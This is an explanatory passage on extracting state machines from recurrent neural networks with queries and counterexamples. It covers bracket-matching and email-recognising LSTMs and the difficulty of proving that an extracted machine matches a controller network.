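In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) searched for mistakes in the machine they extracted. Their algorithm has the network classify chosen strings, proposes a machine, and looks for a counterexample, a string on which the two disagree. For an LSTM that checks whether brackets match, the final machine agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. It handled brackets nested up to eight deep, because each counterexample had added one more level.

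Another LSTM learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 2,000 test strings. The search soon found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The algorithm never produced a good state machine for this network. Its 134-state proposal did little better than chance on the training strings, and the search then ran out of time. For an engineer, the counterexample might still be more useful than a state machine, because it reveals a mistake that did not show up in testing.

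Such a search is harder for a controller because its measurements are continuous and many sequences of them could never occur on the real machine. Work on controllers continues. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, extracts state machines from recurrent policies for partially observable tasks.

State machines are useful partly because engineers can prove things about them. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) gives such proofs for machines extracted from recurrent controllers, but the proofs apply to the networks themselves only under additional conditions. If engineers proved that a machine extracted from the loader's LSTM never speeds up in a sharp turn, they would still have to show that the LSTM and the machine behave the same way in every situation the proof covers.
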